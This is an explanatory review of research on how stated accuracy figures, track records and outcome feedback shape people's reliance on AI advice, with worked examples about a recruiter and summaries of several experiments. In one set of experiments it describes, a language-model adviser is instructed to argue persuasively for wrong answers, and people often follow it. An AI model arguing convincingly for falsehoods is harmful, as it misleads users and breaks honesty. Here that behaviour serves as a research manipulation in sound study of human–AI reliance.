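# Telling people how accurate an AI system is: stated accuracy, track records and performance displays in place of outcome feedback

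## Why would people need to be told how accurate an AI system is?

An AI system's advice is sometimes wrong, so the person using it has to decide how much to rely on it. With many tools, people learn this from experience. A driver whose navigation app keeps choosing the slow road soon stops following it, because every trip ends with an arrival time. People can learn this way only if they find out what was correct soon after getting the advice, and clearly enough to judge the advice by it. Often they don't, and the usual remedy is for developers or employers to tell them how the system performs by giving an accuracy figure, showing past results, or reporting from time to time on how the system has been doing. Any such information is a performance display.

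Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and by then the result will also reflect a new manager, a recession or plain luck. Such questions are common. In a sample of about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026, Anthropic counted roughly 38,000 requests for personal guidance on nine subjects, including careers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) write in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that on historical, interpersonal and political matters a decisive answer may never arrive. No future event will show a reader whether a chatbot correctly explained the causes of an obscure medieval war.

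In hiring, the decision itself hides some of the outcomes. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied how a Fortune 500 firm chose applicants for first-round interviews, but they could see who was eventually hired only among the people the firm had interviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the similar example of a college that never learns how a rejected student would have done. Among interviewed applicants, Li and colleagues found almost no relation between how likely a human recruiter was to pick someone and whether that person got the job. We would expect this if recruiters never see how the people they reject would have done, though haste or bias could also produce it.

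### Terms

Suppose a recruiter at such a firm uses a model that predicts whether interviewing an applicant would lead to a hire. Before selling the model, the vendor tested it on 1,000 old applications that it had not used for training (held-out data), and the model got 850 right. The vendor's figure of 85% is the model's stated accuracy.

The recruiter then interviews 40 people, including some the model advised against. If she learns whether the model's prediction came true for each applicant, she has outcome feedback. Suppose the model was right about 28 of them, so its observed accuracy on her cases is 70%. If the personnel department tells her only "28 out of 40", without saying which 28, she has aggregate feedback. The observed accuracy is the same, but she cannot work out what sort of applicant the model misjudges. A track record is any record of past performance, and it can be more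 detailed than a single total. For example, it might show that the model was right about 18 of 20 would-be analysts but only 10 of 20 would-be consultants.

Reliance means following the model's advice when making a decision. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and people can report one while showing little of the other. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, classifies each decision this way. The AI system in the study was right on 75% of trials. Richer interfaces made participants follow it more often, and their appropriate reliance rose, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. This can happen because a recruiter who always followed a model that was right 75% of the time would score 75% without judging a single application. A performance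 display might therefore improve people's results merely by moving them towards the right overall amount of reliance, which is useful, without helping them spot errors.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how badly people go wrong when they use a system repeatedly and never see the outcomes. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, with some on probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, scaled down to the same size, would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a large language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false.

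The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's original answer. The table gives the switch fraction for that last question, which is the share of participants who changed to the adviser's answer among those who first disagreed with it.

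| Experiment and condition | Helpful history | Mixed history | Unhelpful history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI conversation, outcome feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI conversation, outcome feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. One-line hint, outcome feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
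| 4. AI conversation, outcome feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human conversation, outcome feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four conversations, the share of disagreements in which students switched to the adviser's answer rose from 80% to 95% for the helpful adviser and fell from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful one. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers, and a model that had argued for four wrong answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had argued for four right ones.

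Both of these experiments ended on a question the student was very unsure about, which made it easy to switch answers. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to conditions and ended on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. With feedback, students followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which had been consistently wrong, 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Chance could easily produce that ten-point gap, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. But the result does mean that, without feedback, four conversations had taught students nothing they could use.

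Every student in the 67% gave up a correct answer. They had learned from accurate feedback that the adviser had been right four times out of four and that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong, so deferring was reasonable even though it led them to the wrong answer. A record of past performance can help people decide how often to follow a system, but it cannot identify the case where the system is about to fail.

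The students without feedback learned little about the adviser's reliability, although they had some ability to spot bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the model, they came round to 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones. But they did not hold the false answers against the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, students rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one, yet followed it just as much. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their views of an AI system, separates three failures: evidence may not change what people report believing, it may change it too little, or it may change the belief without changing reliance. The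 third can happen even with full feedback. In the first experiment, students who had watched the unhelpful adviser fail four times rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, and 61% of them then took its advice.

The researchers' choice of questions is part of the explanation, though. Each student had answered two of the four early questions correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence. The helpful adviser therefore agreed with the student on the two correct answers and disagreed on the other two, while the unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Lu and Yin found that people who have no results to go on often judge a model by how much it agrees with them, but students could not have told these two advisers apart that way, because both agreed with them equally often. Confidence was not a reliable guide either. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90%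 confidence were wrong.

People who know some of the answers can learn about an AI system's accuracy without feedback. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people classify images with a simulated AI system without telling them the results. Some images were easy (a circle, a dog), and others showed invented shapes or animals that few people could name, such as the markhor, a wild goat. When the system began to mislabel the easy images, participants also relied on it less for the obscure ones. Adjusting reliance in this way helps only if the system's accuracy on familiar material resembles its accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues' finding that experience without outcomes failed to calibrate people therefore applies to questions where people knew too little to check the adviser, which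 is when they are most likely to want one.

In the third experiment's hint condition, a line on the screen stated which answer was correct, with no conversation or reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% against 42% overall). With feedback, though, a good history still helped, and on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much it helped. They interpret this as people having learned "cue validity", meaning how often this source's answer turns out to be right, rather than having built up rapport with the model. If so, an accuracy figure should be able to have some of the same effect as a good history, because it gives people that same information.

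The fourth experiment complicates this finding. It recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback, and compared an AI adviser with other participants who had the same instructions to persuade. Across all conversations, the AI adviser succeeded 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A helpful history raised the AI adviser's success on the last question from 55% to 90%, but the humans' rise from 45% to 51% was not significant. Participants thought the helpful humans and the helpful AI adviser had been wrong about equally often, yet only the AI adviser came to seem more reliable. One likely reason is that the humans argued badly even for correct answers, making false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI adviser. The same track record can apparently have more or less effect depending on the explanations that come with it.

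Reliance on the AI adviser was also high before it had any history. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems mostly starts high and is lost rather than gained, although one of their exploratory comparisons showed a good record raising it. If they are right, it will be harder to use a performance display to get people to rely less on a poor system than to get them to rely more on a good one.

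Participants were not told an adviser's record in advance in any of the four experiments, so we don't know whether students in the no-feedback groups would have behaved differently if they had been told, "this adviser was wrong on all of the last four questions". The hint results give some reason to think so, but the 61% who followed an adviser they had watched fail give some reason to doubt it, since a sentence on a screen is presumably less persuasive than four failures seen first-hand. The setting was also artificial. All five conversations took place in one sitting, participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and an adviser instructed to be wrong every time is very different from a commercial product that errs occasionally.

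### Substitutes for seeing outcomes

The simplest substitute for outcome feedback is an accuracy figure given in advance. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether speed daters would want to meet again. Some read in the instructions that the model had been correct on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw a reminder beside each prediction. Users can have such a figure from the first day without ever seeing an outcome, but it has to be calculated from outcomes on other cases, which may not resemble theirs. In hiring, the vendor has much the same problem as the recruiter, because its old applications also have results only for people who were interviewed. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated their own screening models.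 One of their solutions was to estimate results for applicants who weren't interviewed from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which is sound only if recruiters didn't choose whom to interview using relevant information missing from the résumés.

A periodic summary addresses the mismatch by reporting the system's accuracy on the user's own cases. Yin and colleagues showed participants their own accuracy and the model's after 20 predictions, halfway through the experiment. Both the model's accuracy in this summary and the accuracy stated in the instructions affected how far people trusted the model. Summaries suit work where outcomes become known late, so that someone can collect them and report the results at the end of a quarter or a year. They can't cover applicants nobody interviewed, because those outcomes never become known. Summaries also combine all cases, so a recruiter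 who reads "28 out of 40" still doesn't know that most of the errors involve consultants.

A record by task would show her that, because it replaces the single figure of 70% with 90% for analysts and 50% for consultants. She could then follow the model for analysts and disregard it for consultants. Pareek and colleagues observed people judging a system's accuracy on unfamiliar cases from its accuracy on familiar ones, and a record by task would discourage this where the two differ. But it requires more data. Twenty interviews per role give only a rough estimate of either percentage, and finer categories would leave fewer interviews in each. Someone also has to choose the categories before knowing where the model is weak. For the question about the medieval war, the record could cover only questions that historians have already settled, and the reader would have to assume that the model does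 as well on unsettled ones.

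## How far should an accuracy figure change what a person does?

Suppose the recruiter knows how often the model is right about applicants and how often she is right without it. If she knows nothing else, her best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate, the model or her own judgment. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) say that people who work with alarm systems should do the task by hand if they are better at it than the system, and rely on the system if it is better, even though it makes mistakes.

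An accuracy figure should change behaviour completely or not at all. A recruiter who is right 60% of the time should ignore a model that is right 55% of the time and always follow one that is right 65% of the time. Raising the model's accuracy from 65% to 95% would make her decisions much better, but it wouldn't change what she should do.

A person who is less accurate than an 80% accurate system, and can't tell its good advice from its bad, does worse by following it about 80% of the time than by always following it. Following it 80% of the time resembles a habit that psychologists call probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes a choice between two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Someone who presses the first button on 70% of trials wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who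 always presses it wins 70%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate the same 58% for a person who follows a 70% accurate system on 70% of yes-or-no cases, gives the opposite answer on the rest, and can't tell its good advice from its bad. If the system is 80% accurate and the person follows it on 80% of cases, the score is 68%. The recruiter would score 76% if she used her own answer, rather than the opposite of the model's, on a random fifth of applicants, which is still less than the 80% she would score by always following the model.

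Following an 80% accurate system 80% of the time doesn't give a person the ability to recognise its errors, although someone who recognised every error would follow it that often. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right on seven cases out of ten and a person overrides it three times. The person scores 100% if those three cases are the errors and 40% if none of them is.

### When the user and the system disagree

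Now let the recruiter make up her own mind before she sees the model's answer. The model is right 80% of the time and she is right 60% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong where the model is wrong. Out of 100 applicants, we would expect:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter right | 48 | 12 |
| Recruiter wrong | 32 | 8 |

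With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 56 cases. They disagree in the other 44, and the model is right in 32 of those, or 73%. This is lower than its overall 80% because her disagreement is some evidence against the model, but the model's answer is still more likely to be right than hers.

If she can't tell which disagreements the model is right about, she might switch to its answer in a share *s* of them. She keeps the 48 cases where both were right, gains 32*s* and keeps 12(1 − *s*) of those where only she was right. Her final accuracy is 0.48 + 0.32*s* + 0.12(1 − *s*), or 0.60 + 0.20*s*. Switching in 30% of the disagreements gives 66% accuracy, and switching in all of them gives 80%. Each extra switch helps on average, so she does best by always switching.

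Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a more general formula that treats switching to correct advice and switching to wrong advice separately. For the recruiter, it gives 0.60 + 0.32*h* − 0.12*f*, where *h* is the share of correct opposing advice she accepts and *f* is the share of wrong opposing advice she accepts. If she accepted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, like the people in their ten datasets, she would score 68%. Perfect judgement would give her 92%, because she and the model share eight errors. Always following the model would give her 80%. To beat that, she would have to accept more than 62.5% of the correct opposing advice, even if she rejected all the wrong advice.

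Some researchers measure reliance by the agreement fraction, the share of a user's final answers that match the system's, but this can be misleading here. A recruiter who ignores the model still matches it in 56 of every 100 cases. If she switches to the model's answer in 24 of the 44 disagreements, she matches an 80% accurate model exactly 80% of the time. That looks well judged, but if she chooses those 24 at random, her accuracy is about 71%.

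In practice, the recruiter's and the model's errors are seldom independent, since a polished résumé might mislead both. The formula 0.60 + 0.20*s* still holds, because the cases where only the model is right must outnumber those where only she is right by 20 in every 100, the difference between their accuracies. The 73% does change, and could be anything from 67% to 100% depending on how far their errors overlap.

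Overlap in their errors matters more when the two agree. With independent errors, an answer they share is right 86% of the time (48 of 56). If the model errs only on applicants she also misjudges, a shared answer is right 75% of the time, so agreement should reassure her less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who miss this overlap and treat a system's advice as independent of what they already know. They count the shared evidence twice. In the paper's model, this can make their decisions worse than without the advice, even when the advice contains some new information.

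With more than two judges, the less accurate ones can sometimes outvote the best. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) describes a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that the best way to combine independent yes-or-no opinions is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. An 80% accurate model gets a weight of 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2) and a 60% accurate recruiter gets 0.41. One such recruiter, or even three who agree, cannot outvote the model, but four who agree can.

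All of this assumes that every error is equally bad. If good and bad applicants are equally common and missing a good one is more than about 2.7 times as bad as wasting an interview, the recruiter should interview anyone she favours, even against the model's advice.

### The other accuracy figure

The rule compares the system's accuracy with the person's, but a performance display usually gives only the system's. People have to estimate their own, and they may do it badly. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products as intact or faulty by the lengths of bars in a picture. They aimed for a task on which people working alone would be right about 80% of the time, and gave each student a system whose signals were right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students' confidence in their own work was about equal to their trust in the better system, although the system was clearly more accurate. They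 relied on it too little, but also made some use of the worse system, which they should have ignored. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people see the arrangement as teamwork, in which each side should contribute.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defends using a rational standard of this kind to interpret people's choices, even if they aren't expected to behave rationally. It also warns against faulting people who lacked the information to identify a good decision. A participant who knows the system's accuracy but not her own is arguably in that position.

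Her own accuracy also varies from case to case. A recruiter who has spent years in accounting may be right about accountants far more often than her average of 60%. If the model is equally accurate on all applicants, she should override it only where her own chance of being right is above 80%. If she is right 95% of the time on 20 applicants out of 100 and follows the model on the rest, she will score 83%, compared with 80% for the model alone. But this works only if she is right about as often as she thinks she is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of very confident answers were wrong. If she is wrong that often on the 20 applicants she feels sure about, her score falls to 75%.

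### Combining a stated figure with one's own results

A recruiter who needs to know how accurate a model is on her own applicants may have two sources of evidence. Suppose the model got 450 of the vendor's 500 held-out cases right (90%). She has since learned the outcomes for 20 of her own applicants, and the model was right about 16 of them (80%). If the vendor's cases are just like hers, she can add the two sets together. The total is 466 right out of 520, or 89.6%, so her own results hardly change the estimate.

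But the vendor's cases may come from other firms or earlier years. She can allow for this by counting them as fewer cases. If she counts the 500 as only ten, nine of them right, the combined figure is 25 out of 30, or 83%. Counting them as 100 would give 88%. The right weight depends on how closely she judges the test cases to resemble her own, so 50,000 more vendor tests of the same kind wouldn't remove the doubt, though more results of her own could. After 200 applicants with 160 right, a weight of ten gives 80% and the full weight of 500 gives 87%.

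Four errors in 20 cases are still weak evidence that the vendor's figure of 90% doesn't apply to her. The usual 95% confidence interval for 16 right out of 20 runs from roughly 58% to 92%, which includes the vendor's figure. A model that was right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of sets of 20 cases.

A recruiter who is right 60% of the time should follow the model whether its accuracy is 83% or 89.6%, so the choice of weight makes no practical difference to her. The choice does matter for a recruiter who is right 85% of the time, because she should follow the model at 89.6% and ignore it at 83%. Real users may also revise their estimates more slowly than this arithmetic warrants.

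### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places?

An overall accuracy figure gives the recruiter no reason to override one answer rather than another, however well she estimates it, because it assigns them all the same chance of being right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that people who defer on the basis of past performance alone can never do better than the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate. To do better, they need to know something about the particular case. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there.

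Fok and Weld object to calling reliance appropriate only when the system turns out to be right. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, is unsure of an answer and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the system is wrong in that case, the definition makes deferring inappropriate, although it was plainly the sensible choice. They prefer to judge the strategy by what the person could have known beforehand.

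People who try to correct an accurate system often introduce as many errors as they fix. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two images showed the same face, with help from a system that was 95% accurate. On average, they did worse than the system alone. Eight participants corrected both of the system's errors but also overturned two of its correct answers, which left them at exactly 95%. However, 37 participants beat the system, and 15 of them scored 100%.

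Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate relying on a system too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. They compare a person's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from the all-or-nothing rule.
- The benchmark is the best possible score from choosing case by case between the person's own answer and the system's, using everything the person can see.
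- The third score is the best possible for someone who sides with the system in the same share of disagreements as the actual person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The gap between the third score and the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark to compare experiments.

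Suppose the applicants' files contain enough information to settle every disagreement between the recruiter and the model, so the benchmark is 92%. She misses this information, switches to the model's answer in a random 22 of the 44 disagreements and scores 70%. She would have scored 82% with the right 22 switches, so her reliance loss is 10 percentage points and her discrimination loss is 12. If she then learns the model's accuracy and starts following the model every time, her score rises to 80%. Her discrimination loss falls to zero because she no longer chooses between cases, but her reliance loss grows to 12 points. By this measure she now relies on the model too much, although she is doing the best she can with overall figures alone. The two losses are useful for diagnosis, but a fall in reliance loss does not necessarily mean better decisions.

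Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with this help than either people or the system did alone. They followed the system somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from ideal performance came from accepting the system's advice on the wrong questions, a problem that better overall calibration could hardly have fixed. The analysis generously assumed that an ideal decision-maker could learn the right choice for every case in the data, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

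In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, while the system was right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that participants almost always did worse than if they had simply followed the system, and that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgments. One group saw the system's accuracy and another saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced its answer. The two groups had similar reliance losses (from following the system too often or too rarely), but the group that saw the accuracy figure had a smaller discrimination loss (from misjudging which answers to follow). This is surprising, because the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people compared it with their own certainty and overrode the system only when they felt very sure.

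## Which counts for more, the accuracy people are told or the accuracy they see?

The recruiter has a vendor's figure of 90% and a result of 16 out of 20 on her own applicants, and must decide how much weight to give each. Most of what we know about how people weigh stated and observed accuracy comes from the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, which had almost 3,800 participants. Both mattered, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. Other researchers often shorten this to the claim that observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy. That claim has decent support, but "observed" had an unusual meaning in these experiments.

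### Forty speed dates

Yin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants saw basic facts about the two people, how one of them had divided 100 points among six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how that person had then rated the other. Participants predicted whether that person wanted a second meeting, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

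The largest experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. The models gave identical answers on the 40 dates in the experiment, so everyone received the same advice, and any systematic difference between the groups had to come from what they had read about accuracy.

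Participants never learned whether any particular prediction was right. After 20 dates, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy and the model's accuracy, which was 80% for everyone. They then worked through the other 20 dates. Half of them also earned ten cents for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference to how much they followed the model.

Before the feedback screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the rest. The groups told 60%, 70% or nothing behaved much alike, so stating an accuracy of only 60% did little to reduce reliance, perhaps because people had already expected about that. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment with AI systems that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, fits this explanation. Disclosing the accuracy reduced reliance when the figure was lower than people had expected,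 and changed little when it matched their expectations.

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of the stated figure with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between people that is associated with their group. Suppose two equally large groups switch to the model's answer in 35% and 50% of disagreements on average, and individuals vary around their own group's average with a standard deviation of 30 points. Each group's average is 7.5 points from the overall average. The variance is then 7.5² ≈ 56 between groups and 30² = 900 within them, so η² is 56/956, or about 0.06.

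In the experiment, before the feedback screen, the accuracy people were told accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction (η² = 0.061) and about 4% of the variation in the agreement fraction (η² = 0.036), which is a less precise measure.

After the screen, η² fell to 0.014 for switching and 0.007 for agreement, a quarter of the earlier values or less, though both effects were still statistically significant. The decline looks steeper than it was because η² depends on the square of the distance between groups. If individuals varied as much as they had earlier, the groups were about half as far apart, so stated accuracy had lost roughly half its influence on behaviour. People told 70% were no longer distinguishable from people told 90% or 95%, although those told 60% still switched less often.

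### When the two figures clash

An observed accuracy of 80% is not far from most of the stated figures. Yin and colleagues widened the gap in another experiment with 757 people. Participants read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the screen halfway through showed either 55% or 100%.

In the first half, people told the model was 90% accurate followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. This difference persisted among those who then saw an accuracy of 100%, but was no longer detectable among those who saw 55%. In the 55% group, differences as large as those that remained would occur by chance about half the time if the stated accuracy had no effect.

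Poor results do not always cancel a stated figure. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, Yin and colleagues told participants that the system's accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and the screen reported 55%, 80% or 100%. This time the stated figure still made a difference in the second half, even for people who had seen 55%.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the stated figures, which was 40 points in the third experiment and 30 in the second. With fewer than 200 people in each group, a small effect is hard to detect. People told 60% may behave too much like both the 50% and 90% groups for the experiment to separate them from either, even though it can separate those two groups from each other. In that case, the difference between the 60% and 90% groups persisted but became too small to detect.

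There are other possible reasons. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right 50% of the time, so people may have taken that figure to mean the model was useless, while still expecting some help from a model described as 60% accurate. The advice people went on to receive also differed. In the second experiment, people who had seen 55% accuracy then received advice that was again right only 55% of the time, whereas everyone in the third experiment received advice that was right 80% of the time in the second half.

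None of this directly tests whether the effect of a stated figure depends on what people see later. A significant difference after one screen but not after another doesn't establish that the effect differs between them. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran that test on the same speed-dating task, with stated accuracies of 60% and 90% and observed accuracies of 55% and 95%. A higher stated figure made people switch to the model's prediction more often only if the observed accuracy was high. A vendor's claim of 90% accuracy therefore seems to keep some influence if the model then does well, but to lose most of it if the model does badly.

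### What people compare

After seeing the feedback screen, a user knows the model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and her own accuracy. Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that might lead her to revise her trust: the model's observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, her own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy, and her own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy.

The agreement fraction rose in every group after people learned that the model had scored 80%, even among those told its accuracy was 90% or 95%. If people compared results with promises, those groups should have followed the model less, so mild disappointment with it evidently did not drive their response.

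To separate the two remaining explanations, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 people who had scored above the stated figure of 60% or 70% but below the observed 80%. These people followed the model more, whereas people who compared themselves with the stated figure would have thought they were better than the model and followed it less. Those told 60% raised their switch fraction by 15 points if they were paid a flat rate and by 11 points if they also earned bonuses. Those told 70% raised theirs by about 22 points, but there were only 30 of them and the rise could be due to chance.

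The remaining explanation is that people compared their own score with the model's observed score. This also fits the increase in reliance on the model in nearly every group after the scores were shown. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone learned that the model was better at the task than they were. An ideal decision-maker with only these overall figures would have followed the model every time, but average switch fractions stayed between about 20% and 60%.

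The exception was people who had read 90%, saw the model score 55%, and scored below 55% themselves. The model was still more accurate than they were, so they should have relied on it more, but their reliance barely changed. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gap between the stated and actual accuracy weakened the effect of comparing their own accuracy with the model's. People may have wondered what else was wrong with the model, or with the experimenter, after seeing a score 35 points below the stated figure.

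This analysis was exploratory, and everyone saw the feedback screen, so it can't show how reliance would have changed without feedback. After 20 predictions, people may have followed the model more because they were tired of disagreeing with it. The third experiment is less open to this explanation because it compared people who had done the same amount of work and received identical advice in the second half. Those who had seen the model perform more accurately followed it more, whichever accuracy figure they had been told.

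### Two reports of accuracy

In these experiments, the researchers reported both the "stated" and the "observed" accuracy as figures. Participants received the observed accuracy as aggregate feedback, a single percentage for 20 cases, and did not watch the model succeed or fail. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, people with feedback saw the correct answer after every conversation. So we can't tell from the speed-dating results whether watching outcomes one at a time has more influence than reading a figure.

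The comparison is between an accuracy figure for a large set of other people's cases and one for the user's own last 20. It is sensible to give the second figure some extra weight. But the two reports also differed in ways unrelated to whose cases they described.

Participants saw the observed accuracy together with their own score, so they could compare the two. People given only the stated accuracy had to guess their own. Some of the influence that researchers attribute to observed accuracy could therefore come from the comparison. Researchers could test this by giving people 20 practice cases and then showing them their own score beside the vendor's figure. If the stated accuracy then became much more persuasive, the comparison would explain a good part of the result. Yin and colleagues recommend something similar for workplaces, where people could make some predictions by themselves before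 they start using a model.

Repetition favored the stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues displayed it beside each of the model's 40 predictions but displayed the observed accuracy only once, which makes the observed figure's influence more impressive. The stated figure's remaining influence in the second half may also depend on people having it constantly in view. A figure that someone reads once in a manual could lose its influence faster.

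The third experiment was also complicated by the advice itself. A model that scores 100% on 20 cases gives different advice from one that scores 55%, so the groups differed in the predictions they received as well as in the result they later read. Some people may have noticed that the poorer model's answers were odd. Lu and Yin's work on agreement suggests another possible influence, since an accurate model agrees more often with anyone who does better than chance. This effect was probably small here. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right about 54% of the time in the first half, when they worked alone. If their errors were independent of the model's, they would have agreed with a 95% accurate model on 53% of cases and with a 55% accurate one on 50%, a difference of less than one case in 20. Real errors are seldom independent, though, so the advice may still have had some effect.

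The evidence supports only a narrow conclusion, that a recent summary of the model's results on a person's own cases, shown next to that person's own score, affects reliance more than a general accuracy figure from the vendor.

### Comparing the sizes directly

The largest of the original experiments gave everyone the same observed accuracy, so it could show that the stated figure lost influence, but not how much influence the observed figure had. Rechkemmer and Yin varied both figures, along with the model's confidence score, which is its estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is right. They randomly assigned 1,224 people to eight groups, one for each combination of stated accuracy (60% or 90%), observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and confidence range (0.5 to 0.8 or 0.8 to 1).

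The procedure was otherwise much as before, except that participants also estimated the chance that the model was right after each final answer. This let the researchers measure belief separately from behaviour. In the second half, reminders of both the stated and the observed accuracy appeared beside every prediction, so neither figure had the advantage of repetition. All eight groups received the same yes-or-no advice in that half, and 16 of the 20 predictions were correct.

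The table shows the differences that Rechkemmer and Yin report between the high and low groups in the second half. They are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What differed between groups | Belief that the model was right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
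|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score, 0.5–0.8 or 0.8–1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy, 60% or 90% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, 55% or 95% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had about four times as much effect on switching as stated accuracy did. It accounted for 12.6% of the variation in switching (η²), against 0.9% for stated accuracy. For agreement, the shares were 2.9% and 0.6%.

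The comparison slightly favors observed accuracy, because the observed accuracies were 40 points apart and the stated ones only 30. If the effect is proportional to the gap, a 30-point gap in observed accuracy would have given a d of about 0.56 for switching, still three times the effect of stated accuracy. This is the best evidence that observed accuracy outweighs stated accuracy. It doesn't show why, because the summary screen again included people's own scores.

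### Confidence scores changed beliefs but not behaviour

High confidence scores made people think the model was more likely to be right. In the first half, among people whose model was actually 55% accurate, high scores raised the average estimate of its accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. But high scores did not reliably make people follow the model more often, and they had no detectable effect on this in the second half.

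Rechkemmer and Yin think the effect on belief may be partly an artefact. Participants saw a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then gave their own estimate on the same scale, so the model's number may have served as a starting point. They also suggest that people treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as only an estimate, and stop paying attention to the confidence score once they know the accuracy.

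They also suggest that people follow a model only when their belief in it passes some threshold. This would make the result quite reasonable for anyone who already thought the model was the better choice. But people who thought so should have followed the model nearly always, and they didn't.

Confidence scores may still be useful despite this result. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw generally high scores with people who saw generally low ones. The scores would be more valuable if people used them case by case, following the model where it is confident and thinking harder where it is not. Group averages are weak evidence of whether people did that. Three of the four models were also poorly suited to this use, because their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right (correlations between 0.18 and 0.28, against 0.64 for the fourth).

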